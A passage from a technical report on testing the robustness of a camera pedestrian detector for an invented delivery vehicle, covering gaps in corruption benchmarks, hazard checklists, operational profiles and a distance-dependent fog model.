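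Little of this transfers to the delivery vehicle, which has one camera and must stop if that camera fails. ImageNet-C and nuScenes-C score only whether the network still gets the scene right, not whether the vehicle stops, so they cover just one of the two ways to meet the requirement.

### Everyday degradations missing from the lists

ImageNet-C and nuScenes-C both include fog, snow, motion blur and changes in brightness. The table shows whether they include ten other things that happen to cameras on ordinary roads. It also covers ImageNet-ES, which Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* and made by photographing pictures on a screen under real changes in light and camera settings. "Partly" means that the set contains a simplified or related change.

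| Everyday degradation | ImageNet-C and its detection versions | nuScenes-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | Partly (mud, only in the extra corruptions) | Absent | Absent |
| Droplets on the lens | Partly (rain, only in the extra corruptions) | Absent | Absent |
| Low sun in the picture | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Exposure errors | Partly (brightness and contrast) | Partly (brightness and darkness) | Covered |
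| Optical aberration | Partly (defocus) | Absent | Absent |
| Video compression faults | Partly (JPEG stills) | Partly (lost frames) | Absent |
| Misaligned camera | Absent (small tilts and shifts in ImageNet-P) | Absent | Absent |
| Worn road markings | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Several degradations at once | Absent | Absent | Partly (light and camera settings) |
| Change over time | Absent (short sequences in ImageNet-P) | Partly (lost frames) | Absent |

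The table lists low sun as absent, even though both synthetic sets contain a brightness corruption, because that corruption brightens the whole picture. A low sun bleaches one part and leaves the rest dark. A pedestrian in the bleached part disappears, while the average brightness may hardly change. This is probably the most serious gap in the table for the delivery vehicle, which can turn a corner straight into the sun.

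*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticised ImageNet-C for leaving out occlusions, shifts and rotations. ImageNet-C also leaves out combinations of corruptions, for the practical reason that there are so many. Its 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, and with five severities for each member of a pair, that makes 2,625 conditions instead of 75. The order matters too, because blur smooths away noise only when it is applied after the noise. Real cameras do encounter combinations, such as droplets, darkness and reflections on a wet evening.

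These benchmarks also omit worn road markings, which are a change in the road rather than a fault in the camera. The omission hardly matters for testing a pedestrian detector, but it means developers can't use these benchmarks to test how lane-keeping software handles worn markings.

### What an omission can cost

An empty cell in the table doesn't prove that detectors fail there. For exposure, though, Baek and colleagues measured the loss. They took 2,000 ImageNet pictures, showed them on a large screen in a dark room, and photographed each one many times with the ceiling lamps on and off. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used the camera's automatic exposure and 27 manual combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The whole set has 202,000 photographs. The table gives the percentage of pictures that four of their networks named correctly:

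| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 lost more than half of its accuracy with the camera on automatic, the setting most people would call normal. Photographing a screen can't explain most of that loss, because the same network reached 80% with a well-chosen manual setting. The researchers chose that setting using the test pictures themselves, so the 80% is a little inflated. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, but some of the pictures the network recognised best were so pale that a person would struggle with them.

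A glowing screen in a darkened room is an unusual scene for a camera, so the loss of accuracy could be much smaller in a street. Turning on the lamps raised ResNet-50's accuracy with automatic exposure only from 30.0% to 34.4%, so the darkness isn't the main cause. Baek and colleagues acknowledge the flat, luminous screen as a limitation. A successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses objects that don't emit light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes 192,000 new photographs of these objects, which according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) are printed pictures under six kinds of lighting instead of two. The pictures are still flat, so light can't cast shadows across them as it would across a face.

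The same photographs allowed a test that bears on degradation detection. Researchers have developed methods that score how familiar an input looks, so that a system can reject what it doesn't know. Baek and colleagues compared five of them. One of the newest, ViM, was the best at spotting unknown kinds of objects, which is how researchers usually evaluate such methods. On the badly exposed photographs it was among the two worst, and it accepted many images that the network had misnamed. An old and very simple method, which just looks at the network's confidence in its top answer, did better. Had the maker of the delivery vehicle chosen ViM from the usual rankings as its warning system for glare, it might have got one that reports a familiar scene exactly when the camera sees almost nothing. (The test used a classifier rather than a pedestrian detector, so that is a risk to check rather than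 a prediction.)

A benchmark's version of lens errors may also be too simple. ImageNet-C's defocus is a round, even blur. OpticsBench, a set of altered photographs from 2023, replaces it with the shapes that real lens errors produce, such as coma, which smears a point of light into a comet shape. Becker and colleagues explain that a detector that copes with one kind of blur may fail on another that looks much the same, because the causes differ. Defocus depends on aperture and distance, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the camera's software depends on none of these. Even blurs with the same name can differ. The "Gaussian blur" in ImageNet-C's code has a different strength at every level from the one in a collection for judging picture quality.

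Becker and colleagues also ran the detector YOLOv10 on 5,000 COCO photographs with 59 alterations: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on picture quality, and 16 that imitate faults in real cameras and their electronics. The camera faults included abrupt failures that the usual corruptions don't reproduce. With blur or noise, a tester can often anticipate failure as the severity rises. But if a fault is harmless at one level and causes failure at the next, a tester who tries only a few levels could miss the change.

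The effect of leaving out time is harder to quantify. Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation*, studied videos of hands handling objects and tested blur, occlusion, bad lighting, low resolution, missing frames and detection errors. Under severe degradation, a system's accuracy at recognising the action fell from 0.89 to 0.58. Missing frames were among the three most harmful changes. The system could still locate objects, but it failed to track short events such as grasping and releasing. A pedestrian stepping off a kerb is also a short event, but these figures should not be applied to street scenes.

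### Training on the test

A good score on ImageNet-C is meant to show that a network can handle corruptions that were absent from its training data, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the benchmark's corruptions. That rule made sense when networks were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many networks are now trained on images collected across the web, which include plenty of blurred, noisy and over-compressed ones.

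Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures that resemble all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. They concluded that a high score might just reflect what a network had already seen, and they built a replacement with six distortions that hardly ever occur, even on the web. It has five strengths of each, more than 130,000 images and only 16 broad classes, such as dog, chair and boat. To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable at all, they took one large network and trained it on other photographs with the same distortions. The table shows its accuracy in per cent:

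| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in bent vertical strokes | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colours sideways | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker | 88.2 | 97.8 |
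| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The average rose from 57% to 88% after the network trained on precisely these strange images. Anyone who saw only the second column of figures would think it was very good at handling strange images in general, which is the problem that worried the researchers.

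Li and colleagues compared 58 networks with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds for each picture. The best networks matched or beat the best person on most distortions. They were far ahead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards, but people did better than every network on the strongest vertical lines. In similar tests a few years earlier, people had been well ahead. So today's networks can handle at least some changes they have probably never seen, and their good results on ImageNet-C are unlikely to come from familiarity alone.

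It remains unclear how much familiarity with the distortions contributes. Li and colleagues support their claim partly by showing that networks do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. But they had tuned the strongest level of each distortion in LAION-C until either people or a standard network could only guess, so the test was bound to be hard. A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, once with the blurred and noisy web pictures and once without.

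Familiarity with a benchmark's corruptions also isn't obviously a problem for a maker. If the pedestrian detector works in real fog because it was trained on a lot of it, that is a success. Familiarity makes a score weaker evidence only about degradations that the maker didn't think of. LAION-C is a reasonable test for those, but its six distortions were chosen because they are unfamiliar, not because they resemble anything a vehicle's camera delivers. A detector could fail on mosaics and still be safe in traffic, or do well on them and miss a pedestrian against a low sun. None of the six would change an "absent" in the coverage table to "covered".

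Practising for the test is more troublesome when developers deliberately alter their training images. According to Li and colleagues, Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie found in 2021 that popular methods for making networks robust worked well only because their changes to the images resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The developers had followed the rule against training on the test, but they had still trained on images very similar to those in it.

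Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with mild colour changes, and then again with two much stronger methods of altering the images, AugMix and DeepAugment. The stronger methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the real photographs of ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. The 1.3-point drop could be chance, since the test is based on 1,000 underlying pictures, but the gain of nearly six points on ImageNet-C brought no visible benefit with a real camera.

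Their paper also contains a result that points the other way. Another ResNet-50, trained with the same two methods, correctly classified 61.4% of the photographs taken with manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the plain version. But it was also trained on a much larger set of images, so we can't tell whether the methods or the extra images made the difference. Such methods may still be useful, but their benchmark gains are a poor guide to their value.

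Xie and colleagues trained five driving networks on their own corruptions, and the results show how a single summary figure can mislead. After the training, one network, PETR, kept 86% of its clean score on the corrupted recordings, up from 65%. Its scores for snow, darkness and motion blur rose a lot, but the share also rose because its score on clean recordings fell from 0.455 to 0.426. Training on darkened and blurred images didn't help PETR cope with missing ones, and it did slightly worse than before when cameras failed or frames were lost.

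Training with the corruptions did help somewhat. It raised the score of a different network, previously trained only on daytime recordings, from 0.085 to 0.125 on real night recordings, an improvement of almost half. But the same network scored 0.387 by day, so it remained close to useless at night.

The remedy is to hold some mutations back. Michaelis and colleagues reserve the 15 corruptions for the final test and offer the four extra ones for development. *RESBev*, whose network trains on corruptions, reports separate results for those it has trained on and those it has not. Holding back only the highest severity of a corruption used in training is not enough, because the network has still learned what that corruption looks like. Holding back a corruption similar to one used in training is a better check than it may seem, because earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found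 that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

If the maker of the delivery vehicle trains its detector on images with fog from the ImageNet-C code, it should also test the detector on fog generated by a different method. If recall is 0.95 in the ImageNet-C fog and 0.80 in the other, the detector has partly learned patterns specific to the ImageNet-C fog, and the maker should plan with the lower figure.

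### What the standard sets are good for

Despite these gaps, the standard benchmarks are worth running before a maker turns to its own mutations, mainly because they take so little work. The code for the 15 corruptions is free and works on the maker's own recordings as well as on ImageNet. It turns the 1,000 labelled images from the delivery vehicle into 75,000 altered ones, which a detector that handles ten images per second can process in about two hours. The existing boxes can be reused, except those for elastic distortion, which need correcting.

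A fixed public list also makes it harder for testers to change the criteria or pick the results that suit them. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to stop researchers from doing this, and a maker's engineers face the same temptation when they choose the mutations for their own detector.

Standard benchmarks are most useful for comparing detectors. Michaelis and colleagues found that most of the detectors they tried kept about half of their precision on COCO-C, regardless of design. Giving Faster R-CNN a larger network for the first stage, which turns the image into features, raised its score by 5.0 points on clean images and by 5.2 on corrupted ones. More elaborate later stages improved the clean score, but the detectors still kept about 50% of it on corrupted images. These findings can help a team choose a detector before buying or training one, and a private test on one company's recordings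 could not have revealed them.

A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. If the delivery vehicle's detector misses most pedestrians in the mildest fog, the maker has learned something important after two hours of computing, even if the fog is crude. A good result has to be checked against the requirement, which is possible when the benchmark's fog density is given in a physical unit. Foggy Cityscapes, a more realistic set of street scenes that Michaelis and colleagues also used, has three stated fog densities, which by the usual conversion correspond to about 600, 300 and 150 metres of visibility. The delivery vehicle has to work down to 100 metres, so a detector could pass at all three densities without being tested in the thickest fog it has to handle.

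## Choosing mutations that match the place of use

A benchmark contains the same mutations for every user, but the maker of the invented delivery vehicle needs a list that fits its own streets and camera. It first lists everything that could spoil an image there, then cuts the list down to what it has the resources to build and test. Omissions are the main danger, because nothing later in the process reveals them. If nobody lists low sun, a detector that fails in low sun can still pass every test.

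### Following the signal from the street to the network

Light from the sun bounces off a pedestrian, crosses the air, and passes through the lens to a chip, which turns it into numbers. Software then processes those numbers and sends them to the detector. The maker can follow this path and ask at each stage what could go wrong. For the delivery vehicle, the answers might look like this:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Possible mutation |
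|---|---|---|
| Scene | Low sun, deep shadow, reflections from a wet road | Bleach one part of the image and darken the rest |
| Air | Fog, rain, spray from the car ahead | Reduce contrast more for distant objects |
| Lens surface | Droplets, dried mud, scratches | Blur or cover fixed patches |
| Optics | Wrong focus, a camera knocked out of line | Blur, shift or rotate the image |
| Sensor chip | Wrong exposure, noise, dead pixels | Change brightness, add noise, blacken pixels |
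| Image processing | Wrong colours, excessive smoothing | Shift colours, remove fine detail |
| Compression | Blocks and smears | Compress the recording again, more strongly |
| Transfer to the detector | Lost, late or repeated images | Drop, delay or repeat images |

The stage at which a degradation arises determines how it behaves, and therefore how the tester has to imitate it. Fog hides distant pedestrians before near ones. A spot of mud on the lens hides whatever is behind it at any distance, and it covers the same pixels in every image until someone cleans the lens. A lost image doesn't change the images before and after it, so a test on single images can't include it.

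The path also determines the order in which to apply combined mutations. Fog and droplets affect the light before the chip adds noise, and compression comes last. If a tester adds noise before fog, the fog fades the noise along with the scene, which doesn't happen in a camera.

Some stages react to others. When the sun is in the picture, automatic exposure may darken the whole image, so even a pedestrian far from the sun can disappear. Pasting a bright disc onto a recording doesn't change the exposure of the rest of the scene.

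The maker should also check whether the vehicle's detector ever receives compressed images. If the camera sends raw images to the detector and compresses only the stored copies, compression faults don't belong on the list. The maker's test recordings are then unrepresentative, because they contain compression that is absent from the detector's input on the road.

### A checklist of more than 900 hazards

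Following the signal depends on the analysts' memory. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, adds a prompt for each point they might forget. Analysts divide a system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", and ask what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

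*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision in general. The researchers divided the path of the light and the data into seven "locations": light sources, the medium (usually air), single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The locations have 52 parameters in total; those of the medium are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in any HAZOP. The researchers added or adapted the other ten to cover space and time, for example "close", "behind", "faster" and "temporal periodic".

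That makes 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Some are meaningless and others have several meanings. At least three authors covered each location. After a year of work and discussion, the team had 947 entries.

One entry combines the location "light source", the parameter "intensity" and the guide word "more", meaning that a light source shines more strongly than expected. This puts too much light in the scene, and the hazard is that lit objects are overexposed. The entry is too general to test, so the maker of the delivery vehicle has to make it specific. The light source is the sun, and the worst case is a pedestrian close to it in the picture. If the images are 1,280 by 720 pixels and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the sun is in a level camera's view whenever it is less than about 20 degrees above the horizon and within about 33 degrees of the direction of travel. The entry on the maker's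 list could then read: "Sun in the picture, 5, 10 or 15 degrees above the horizon, with a pedestrian 20 metres away and no more than 5 degrees to one side of it."

The other guide words are more useful, because the maker would probably have thought of low sun anyway. "Temporal aperiodic", an irregular change over time, suggests sunlight flashing through a row of trees. "Where else" suggests light from an unexpected direction, such as sunlight reflected in a shop window while the vehicle is driving away from the sun, which a calculation based on the sun's position would miss.

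### What the checklist revealed about KITTI and Middlebury

Zendel and colleagues tried out the checklist on stereo vision, in which an algorithm calculates distances from the images of two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, rejected 552, and could not settle the other 106 by looking at images. They then searched three well-known test sets for at least one example of each relevant hazard:

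| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, street scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has eight times as many image pairs as the newer Middlebury set but only a third more hazards, so a larger test set is not necessarily much more varied. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, surfaces without texture, or objects hiding other objects. All three sets lacked many effects of the air, the sensor, and several light sources at once.

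The researchers then outlined the affected areas and ran six stereo algorithms. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the outlined areas as in whole images, averaging about 1.6 times. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly the same error rate as whole images, so the small size of the areas doesn't explain the difference.

The KITTI results were erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances had trouble with many of the same surfaces as the cameras, including reflective, transparent and very dark ones. It provided a true distance for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the outlined areas. Real hazards can therefore degrade the image and also leave the tester without a correct answer to check against. Mutations avoid this problem because the tester obtains the answer from the clean recording before adding the hazard.

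The experiment shows that experts with the checklist can point to difficult areas, but how much the checklist helped them is unknown because no comparison group worked without it.

In a 2017 follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues found that analysts interpreted the same general entry in quite different ways. For stereo vision, they therefore rewrote the list as precise descriptions of what an image must contain. They cut about 750 entries to 350 in a first pass, then to 117 by merging duplicates and dropping extreme cases. The KITTI sets covered 14 of these hazards, or 12%, compared with 26% two years earlier for almost the same task. A maker's claim to have tested 80% of the relevant hazards therefore means little unless the maker also publishes its list and the reason for each deletion.

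Zendel and colleagues found 48 of the 117 hazards in at least one of the test sets they examined, while 50 appeared in none. The other 19 were presumably the entries they set aside because the area was too small, the true distances were missing or the experts disagreed. The 50 missing hazards included dried mud that blurs part of the image, a crack across the lens, and reflections inside the lens that copy an object to another part of the picture.

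The researchers divided the missing hazards into *border cases*, in which the system should still produce meaningful output, and *negative test cases*, in which it should fail in a defined way, for instance by marking part of its output as invalid. Under the delivery vehicle's requirement, fog with 150 metres of visibility is a border case, and fog with 40 metres is a negative test case, in which the vehicle must stop. The maker should record the expected response beside each mutation.

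One of their rules of thumb would be dangerous here. They suggest that a hazard should affect a reasonably large part of the image, such as one sixty-fourth, which is 14,400 pixels in the delivery vehicle's images. An adult 20 metres away is about 85 pixels high and 34 wide, or 2,900 pixels, so a spot of mud much too small to meet the rule could hide that person completely. The rule may suit stereo algorithms, which testers score over the whole image, but a pedestrian detector also needs tests with small obstructions.

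### Hazards that cameras and lidar share

The maker might add a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so that the vehicle has a second sensor when the camera fails. This helps only if the two don't fail together. Zendel, Huemer and colleagues examined that risk in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023). They added the laser emitter to the model as a separate location, along with parameters for combining single measurements into one map. Five experts listed 136 lidar hazards, each linked to an existing hazard for stereo cameras. The list is therefore strongest on shared problems and probably weaker on faults that affect lidar alone.

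To see whether such joint failures occur on the road, the researchers took about 41,000 frames from A2D2, a set of driving recordings with both sensors. Software picked out 3,455 frames with apparent camera problems, and people then checked the lidar data for each:

| Camera problem | Frames confirmed | Lidar also degraded | Of these, strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 228 (8%) | 4 |
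| Particles, such as spray | 623 | 426 (68%) | 181 |
| Underexposure | 94 | 52 (55%) | 14 |

Lidar looks like a good backup when the camera is overexposed but a poor one in spray. The overexposure result may be too favourable, because in many of those frames the camera had overexposed only a bright sky, without the sun in direct view. The underexposed frames showed dark objects in daylight, so they can't be used to assess driving at night.

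In laboratory tests with one inexpensive lidar about 2.5 metres from various objects, infrared lamps aimed at an object had no noticeable effect. When the researchers placed the same lamps opposite the lidar, the number of measured points around them fell to 57% of the reference. A tester who imitates bright light in lidar data therefore has to specify where the light comes from as well as how strong it is. In the same tests, a round glass pitcher appeared 1.7 metres too far away because many of the pulses went through it and reflected off the wall behind.

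### Faults inside the camera

A camera can also fail on a clear day. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers start from the components and work out how each could fail and what would happen next. This requires more knowledge of the design than HAZOP does, so the maker of the delivery vehicle will need help from the camera's manufacturer.

Becker and colleagues use a list of 17 such problems from a study by Liu and colleagues. Five concern the camera's view and hardware, including fog, an obstructed lens, a damaged focus motor and damaged sensor chips. Eight concern image processing, such as wrong black levels, failed correction of bad pixels and wrong white balance. The last four are circuit board failures: lost synchronisation, a broken sensor, memory errors and a faulty cable connection.

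The measurements of Becker and colleagues can save a tester some work by showing which severity levels to run. Memory errors get steadily worse over the five levels, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio falls from 17.8 to 7.1 decibels. The broken sensor stays at about 19.1 decibels throughout, so testing one level would probably be enough. Faulty gamma correction, which distorts the brightness scale, damages the image much more at level 1 (14.5 decibels) than at level 2 (29.8), so testing only level 2 would wrongly suggest that it is harmless.

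Their measurements, made on single photographs, cover all of the 17 except lost synchronisation. They also name, but do not test, 12 kinds of change over time, including focus that keeps hunting back and forth, flicker, repeated images, and the loss of a key image on which the following compressed images depend. A repeated image is particularly dangerous for the delivery vehicle because the picture is sharp and well exposed but shows the road as it was two seconds earlier, when it was clear.

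Component analysis can reveal faults that have not yet occurred in the fleet. It does not show how often they will occur, and it misses problems that arise without a component fault, such as glare when a working camera points straight at the sun.

### What the maker's own records add

The maker needs evidence from the streets to find out how often each problem occurs. Four kinds of evidence are usually available, and each misses something different.

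*Field logs* contain real images from the camera the system uses, including combinations of conditions that nobody would have thought to simulate. But vehicles usually store images only after a trigger such as hard braking or an uncertain detection. A missed pedestrian may not trigger a recording, since the detector's output is the same as for an empty road. The maker should also store images at random times. An average of one every ten minutes gives about 48 in an eight-hour day, which a person can check in a few minutes.

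Maintenance records show how often staff cleaned a lens, replaced a camera or straightened its mounting, but not when each problem began. If staff clean the lenses every Friday and find mud on one, the vehicle may have driven with it for an hour or a week. Droplets that dry and cameras that recover after overheating never appear in these records.

*Weather data* go back for years, so they cover seasons in which the vehicle has not yet driven. But the nearest station may be at an airport 15 kilometres away, and fog can fill one valley and leave the next one clear. Droplets also stay on the lens after rain stops, so the recorded hours of rain underestimate the hours with droplets. The effect of the sun is easier to estimate, because the maker can calculate the sun's position for any street and time and needs only cloud records.

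*Incident reports* show which degradations lead to harm, and reports about other companies' vehicles let the maker learn before it has an accident itself. But the reports are few, omit most near misses, and depend on someone having recognised the cause. Incidents may also be under-reported, as in the Tesla investigation.

### Comparing the list with a toolkit and a taxonomy

Existing catalogues offer a quick check for gaps. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a software library that alters test images to imitate operating conditions. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* describes 20 risks for cameras on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space, with their causes and effects. Eight of them come with a ready-made mutation:

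- With a mutation: extreme illumination, fog or snow, water droplets, vibration, poor focus, sensor noise, air turbulence and lens distortion.
- Without one: shadows, glare, night mode, an unfamiliar viewing angle, lens dirt, clouds, wrong metadata, text burned into the image, video compression faults, interrupted video, unstable frame rates and sudden camera movements.

If the maker chose its mutations from the toolkit's functions, it would test droplets and fog but not glare or lens dirt, which together affect the vehicle far more often than fog does. The second group also includes all four risks that arise between one image and the next. Some gaps are easy to fill because NRTK can also run functions from Albumentations, another image-altering library. The maker should still list its risks before looking at the software's functions.

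The maker should not copy the severity ratings either. NRTK rates fog, droplets and vibration as high severity and extreme illumination as low, but in the drone tests described at the beginning, darkness reduced the recall of all three detectors to zero. How severe a condition is depends on the detector and its task, so a rating for cameras in general can't replace a test of the maker's own detector.

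The maker can also use the taxonomy that Becker and colleagues published in 2026 to check for missing kinds of mutation. They describe each degradation by its main cause and its main visible effect. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, and the transfer of data. The 11 effects include noise, blur, occlusion and changes over time. The taxonomy combines causes and effects into 12 groups, such as "noise from the sensor" and "weather from the environment". The maker can assign each of its mutations to a group and see which groups are empty.

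The 19 alterations in the style of ImageNet-C include none from three groups: obstruction, failures of the system or data transfer, and changes over time. A maker who relied on that benchmark would have to add alterations from all three. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between groups are partly a matter of convention. They count ImageNet-C's spatter of rain or mud as weather, although their description of the obstruction group includes dirt and droplets. An empty group is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the tests may also miss problems in groups that aren't empty.

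### Cutting the list

Suppose the maker now has 60 possible mutations. Applied to 1,000 recorded images at five severities, they produce 300,000 altered images, which the detector can process in a little over eight hours. Building each mutation and checking that it resembles the real condition it imitates takes much longer. At three working days each, all 60 would take an engineer 180 working days.

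The maker can immediately drop mutations that can't occur in the operational design domain, such as night mode on a vehicle that drives only in daylight. For the rest, the maker needs to estimate how often each one occurs and how serious its effects are. Applying a rough version of the mutation to 100 images is usually enough for a first estimate of the effects. If slightly wrong colours occur on one day in ten but don't make the detector miss any additional pedestrians, the maker can test them later.

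Rare faults with severe consequences have to stay in the mutation set. For example, a camera link might freeze for two seconds once in 10,000 hours. During those two seconds the vehicle would travel 17 metres on an old image, when it has only 7 metres to spare on a dry road. A fleet of 500 vehicles, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would have 100 such freezes a year. If the maker deleted every fault that occurs less than 0.1% of the time, it would delete this one.

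The maker can also drop mutations that duplicate others. *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (Hsiang and Chen, 2024) proposes an algorithm that compares corruptions and removes those that overlap too much, keeping representative ones. The tester sets the permitted overlap. A strict limit shortens the test by leaving fewer corruption types, but it also reduces coverage. Hsiang and Chen developed the method for simulated traffic with rain, fog, camera noise and raindrops on the windscreen, where the number of combinations grows quickly.

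For a detector, a simple measure of the overlap between two mutations is the number of pedestrians that both hide divided by the number that at least one hides. In the invented example, suppose fog hides 300 of the 1,800 people whom the detector finds in clear images, and spray hides 280. If both hide the same 240 people, at least one hides 340, and the overlap is 240/340, or 0.71. Suppose lens dirt also hides 300 people, but fog hides only 90 of them. The overlap between dirt and fog is then 90/510, or 0.18. With a limit of 0.6, the maker could drop spray and keep fog and dirt.

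Comparing which people the detector misses under each mutation is safer than comparing how the images look, since similar-looking degradations can affect a detector differently. However, two unrelated mutations may hide the same people because those people are small and hard to find in any conditions. The overlap can also change when the developers improve the detector. If they train it on fog, it may find people in fog but still miss them in spray. The maker should therefore run the dropped mutations once more before release, at least in rough form.

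### The operational profile

An *operational profile* states how often each condition occurs in actual use. For the delivery vehicle, the maker combines its records into these invented shares of driving time:

| Condition | Share | Hours in 1,000 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 800 | Images stored at random times |
| Low sun | 8% | 80 | Routes, position of the sun, cloud records |
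| Droplets on the lens | 7% | 70 | Random images, rain records |
| Lens dirt | 4% | 40 | Random images, maintenance records |
| Fog | 1% | 10 | Weather stations, random images |

The shares add up to 100% only if the maker assigns each hour to a single condition, even when the lens is dirty and the sun is low. It can choose the condition that impairs the image more, but it should count the combinations separately. If dirt and low sun were independent, they would coincide in 0.32% of driving time (4% of 8%), or about three hours in 1,000. They probably coincide more often in winter, when vehicles throw up dirty water and the sun stays low. Dirt also scatters sunlight across the image, so the two together may be worse than either alone and should have their own mutation.

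The figure for fog is the least certain because ten hours could come from only four foggy mornings, and one more such morning would raise the share from 1% to 1.25%. The annual average also hides seasonal variation. If all ten hours fall in November and the vehicle drives about 83 hours a month, fog makes up 12% of its driving that month.

A condition's share of driving time can differ from its share of pedestrian encounters. Suppose the sun is low mainly when children walk to school, and the vehicle then meets 12 pedestrians an hour instead of the usual 6. If low sun accounts for 8% of driving time, then over 1,000 hours it accounts for 960 of 6,480 encounters, or about 15%. A maker who wants to know how many people the detector will miss should therefore use shares of encounters, if it has the data.

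The test set should include enough images of each condition to measure recall, rather than match the profile's proportions. If it matched them, only 10 of 1,000 test images would show fog, which is far too few to measure a recall of 98%. The profile's shares should instead be used to weight the results when combining them.

### Conditions nobody has thought of

No list will be complete, and Zendel and colleagues planned to extend theirs with experience from tests and from systems in operation. The maker can estimate how much is still missing with the Good–Turing method, which came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German ciphers in the Second World War and which Good later applied to sampling species. Suppose engineers examine 500 stored episodes in which something impaired the camera and sort them by type. If six types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next episode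 will be of a new type is 6/500, or 1.2%.

The estimate assumes that future episodes come from the same streets and seasons as past ones. If the maker has recorded only from April to September, the estimate does not account for salt on the lens in January. It also leaves out anything the engineers failed to notice in the images.

Some surprises will remain, so the vehicle's degradation detection must not depend on recognising the cause. To test this, the maker can withhold a few mutations from the developers and check whether the vehicle still stops when its camera is blocked in a way they didn't prepare for. The maker could also use the mosaics and stickers from LAION-C.

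Engineers can also use each surprise to think of others. If a stored image shows a spider's web across the lens, they can go through the guide words again with the web in mind. "Other than" might suggest a wet leaf or a sticker, "part of" a web over only half the lens, and "temporal periodic" a loose thread that swings in and out of view as the vehicle moves.

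## Building the mutations and checking that they are valid

The maker now has to write a program for each entry on its list to turn a clear recording into a degraded one. Darkening an image requires only the pixels. Adding realistic fog also requires the distance to everything in the picture, and adding a pedestrian requires a suitable position, the right size and a shadow. Each extra element can make the result more realistic but can also be wrong, so the maker should use the simplest method that reproduces what affects the detector.

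The simplest programs apply the same arithmetic operation to every pixel, such as adding 40 to brighten the image or multiplying by 0.5 to darken it. They run in milliseconds, and the tester knows exactly what has changed. They suit degradations that affect the whole picture evenly, such as a wrong colour balance, but they cannot always reproduce even a simple exposure error. If the sky in a recording is pure white, halving the brightness turns it flat grey, whereas a camera with a shorter exposure would have recorded clouds.

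### Fog that depends on distance

Fog scatters away part of the light that travels from a pedestrian to the camera, and it scatters other daylight into the camera's view. The standard model adds the two effects:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is the brightness of a point in the clear recording, $I$ its brightness in fog, $A$ the brightness of the fog itself, and $d$ the distance to the point. The share of the light that gets through is $t$, and $\beta$ describes how dense the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Solving $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $\beta \approx 3.0/V$. (Some authors use 2% instead, which gives 3.9/V and noticeably thicker fog for the same stated visibility, so testers should record which definition they used.)

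Fog adds the same amount of light to two objects at the same distance and multiplies the difference in brightness between them by $t$. For a pedestrian at 20 metres in 200 metres of visibility, $\beta$ is 0.015 and $t = e^{-0.3}$, so about 74% of that difference remains. In 50 metres of visibility, $t = e^{-1.2}$, so about 30% remains.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 10 m | At 20 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
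| 400 m | 93% | 86% | 74% |
| 200 m | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 100 m | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 50 m | 55% | 30% | 9% |

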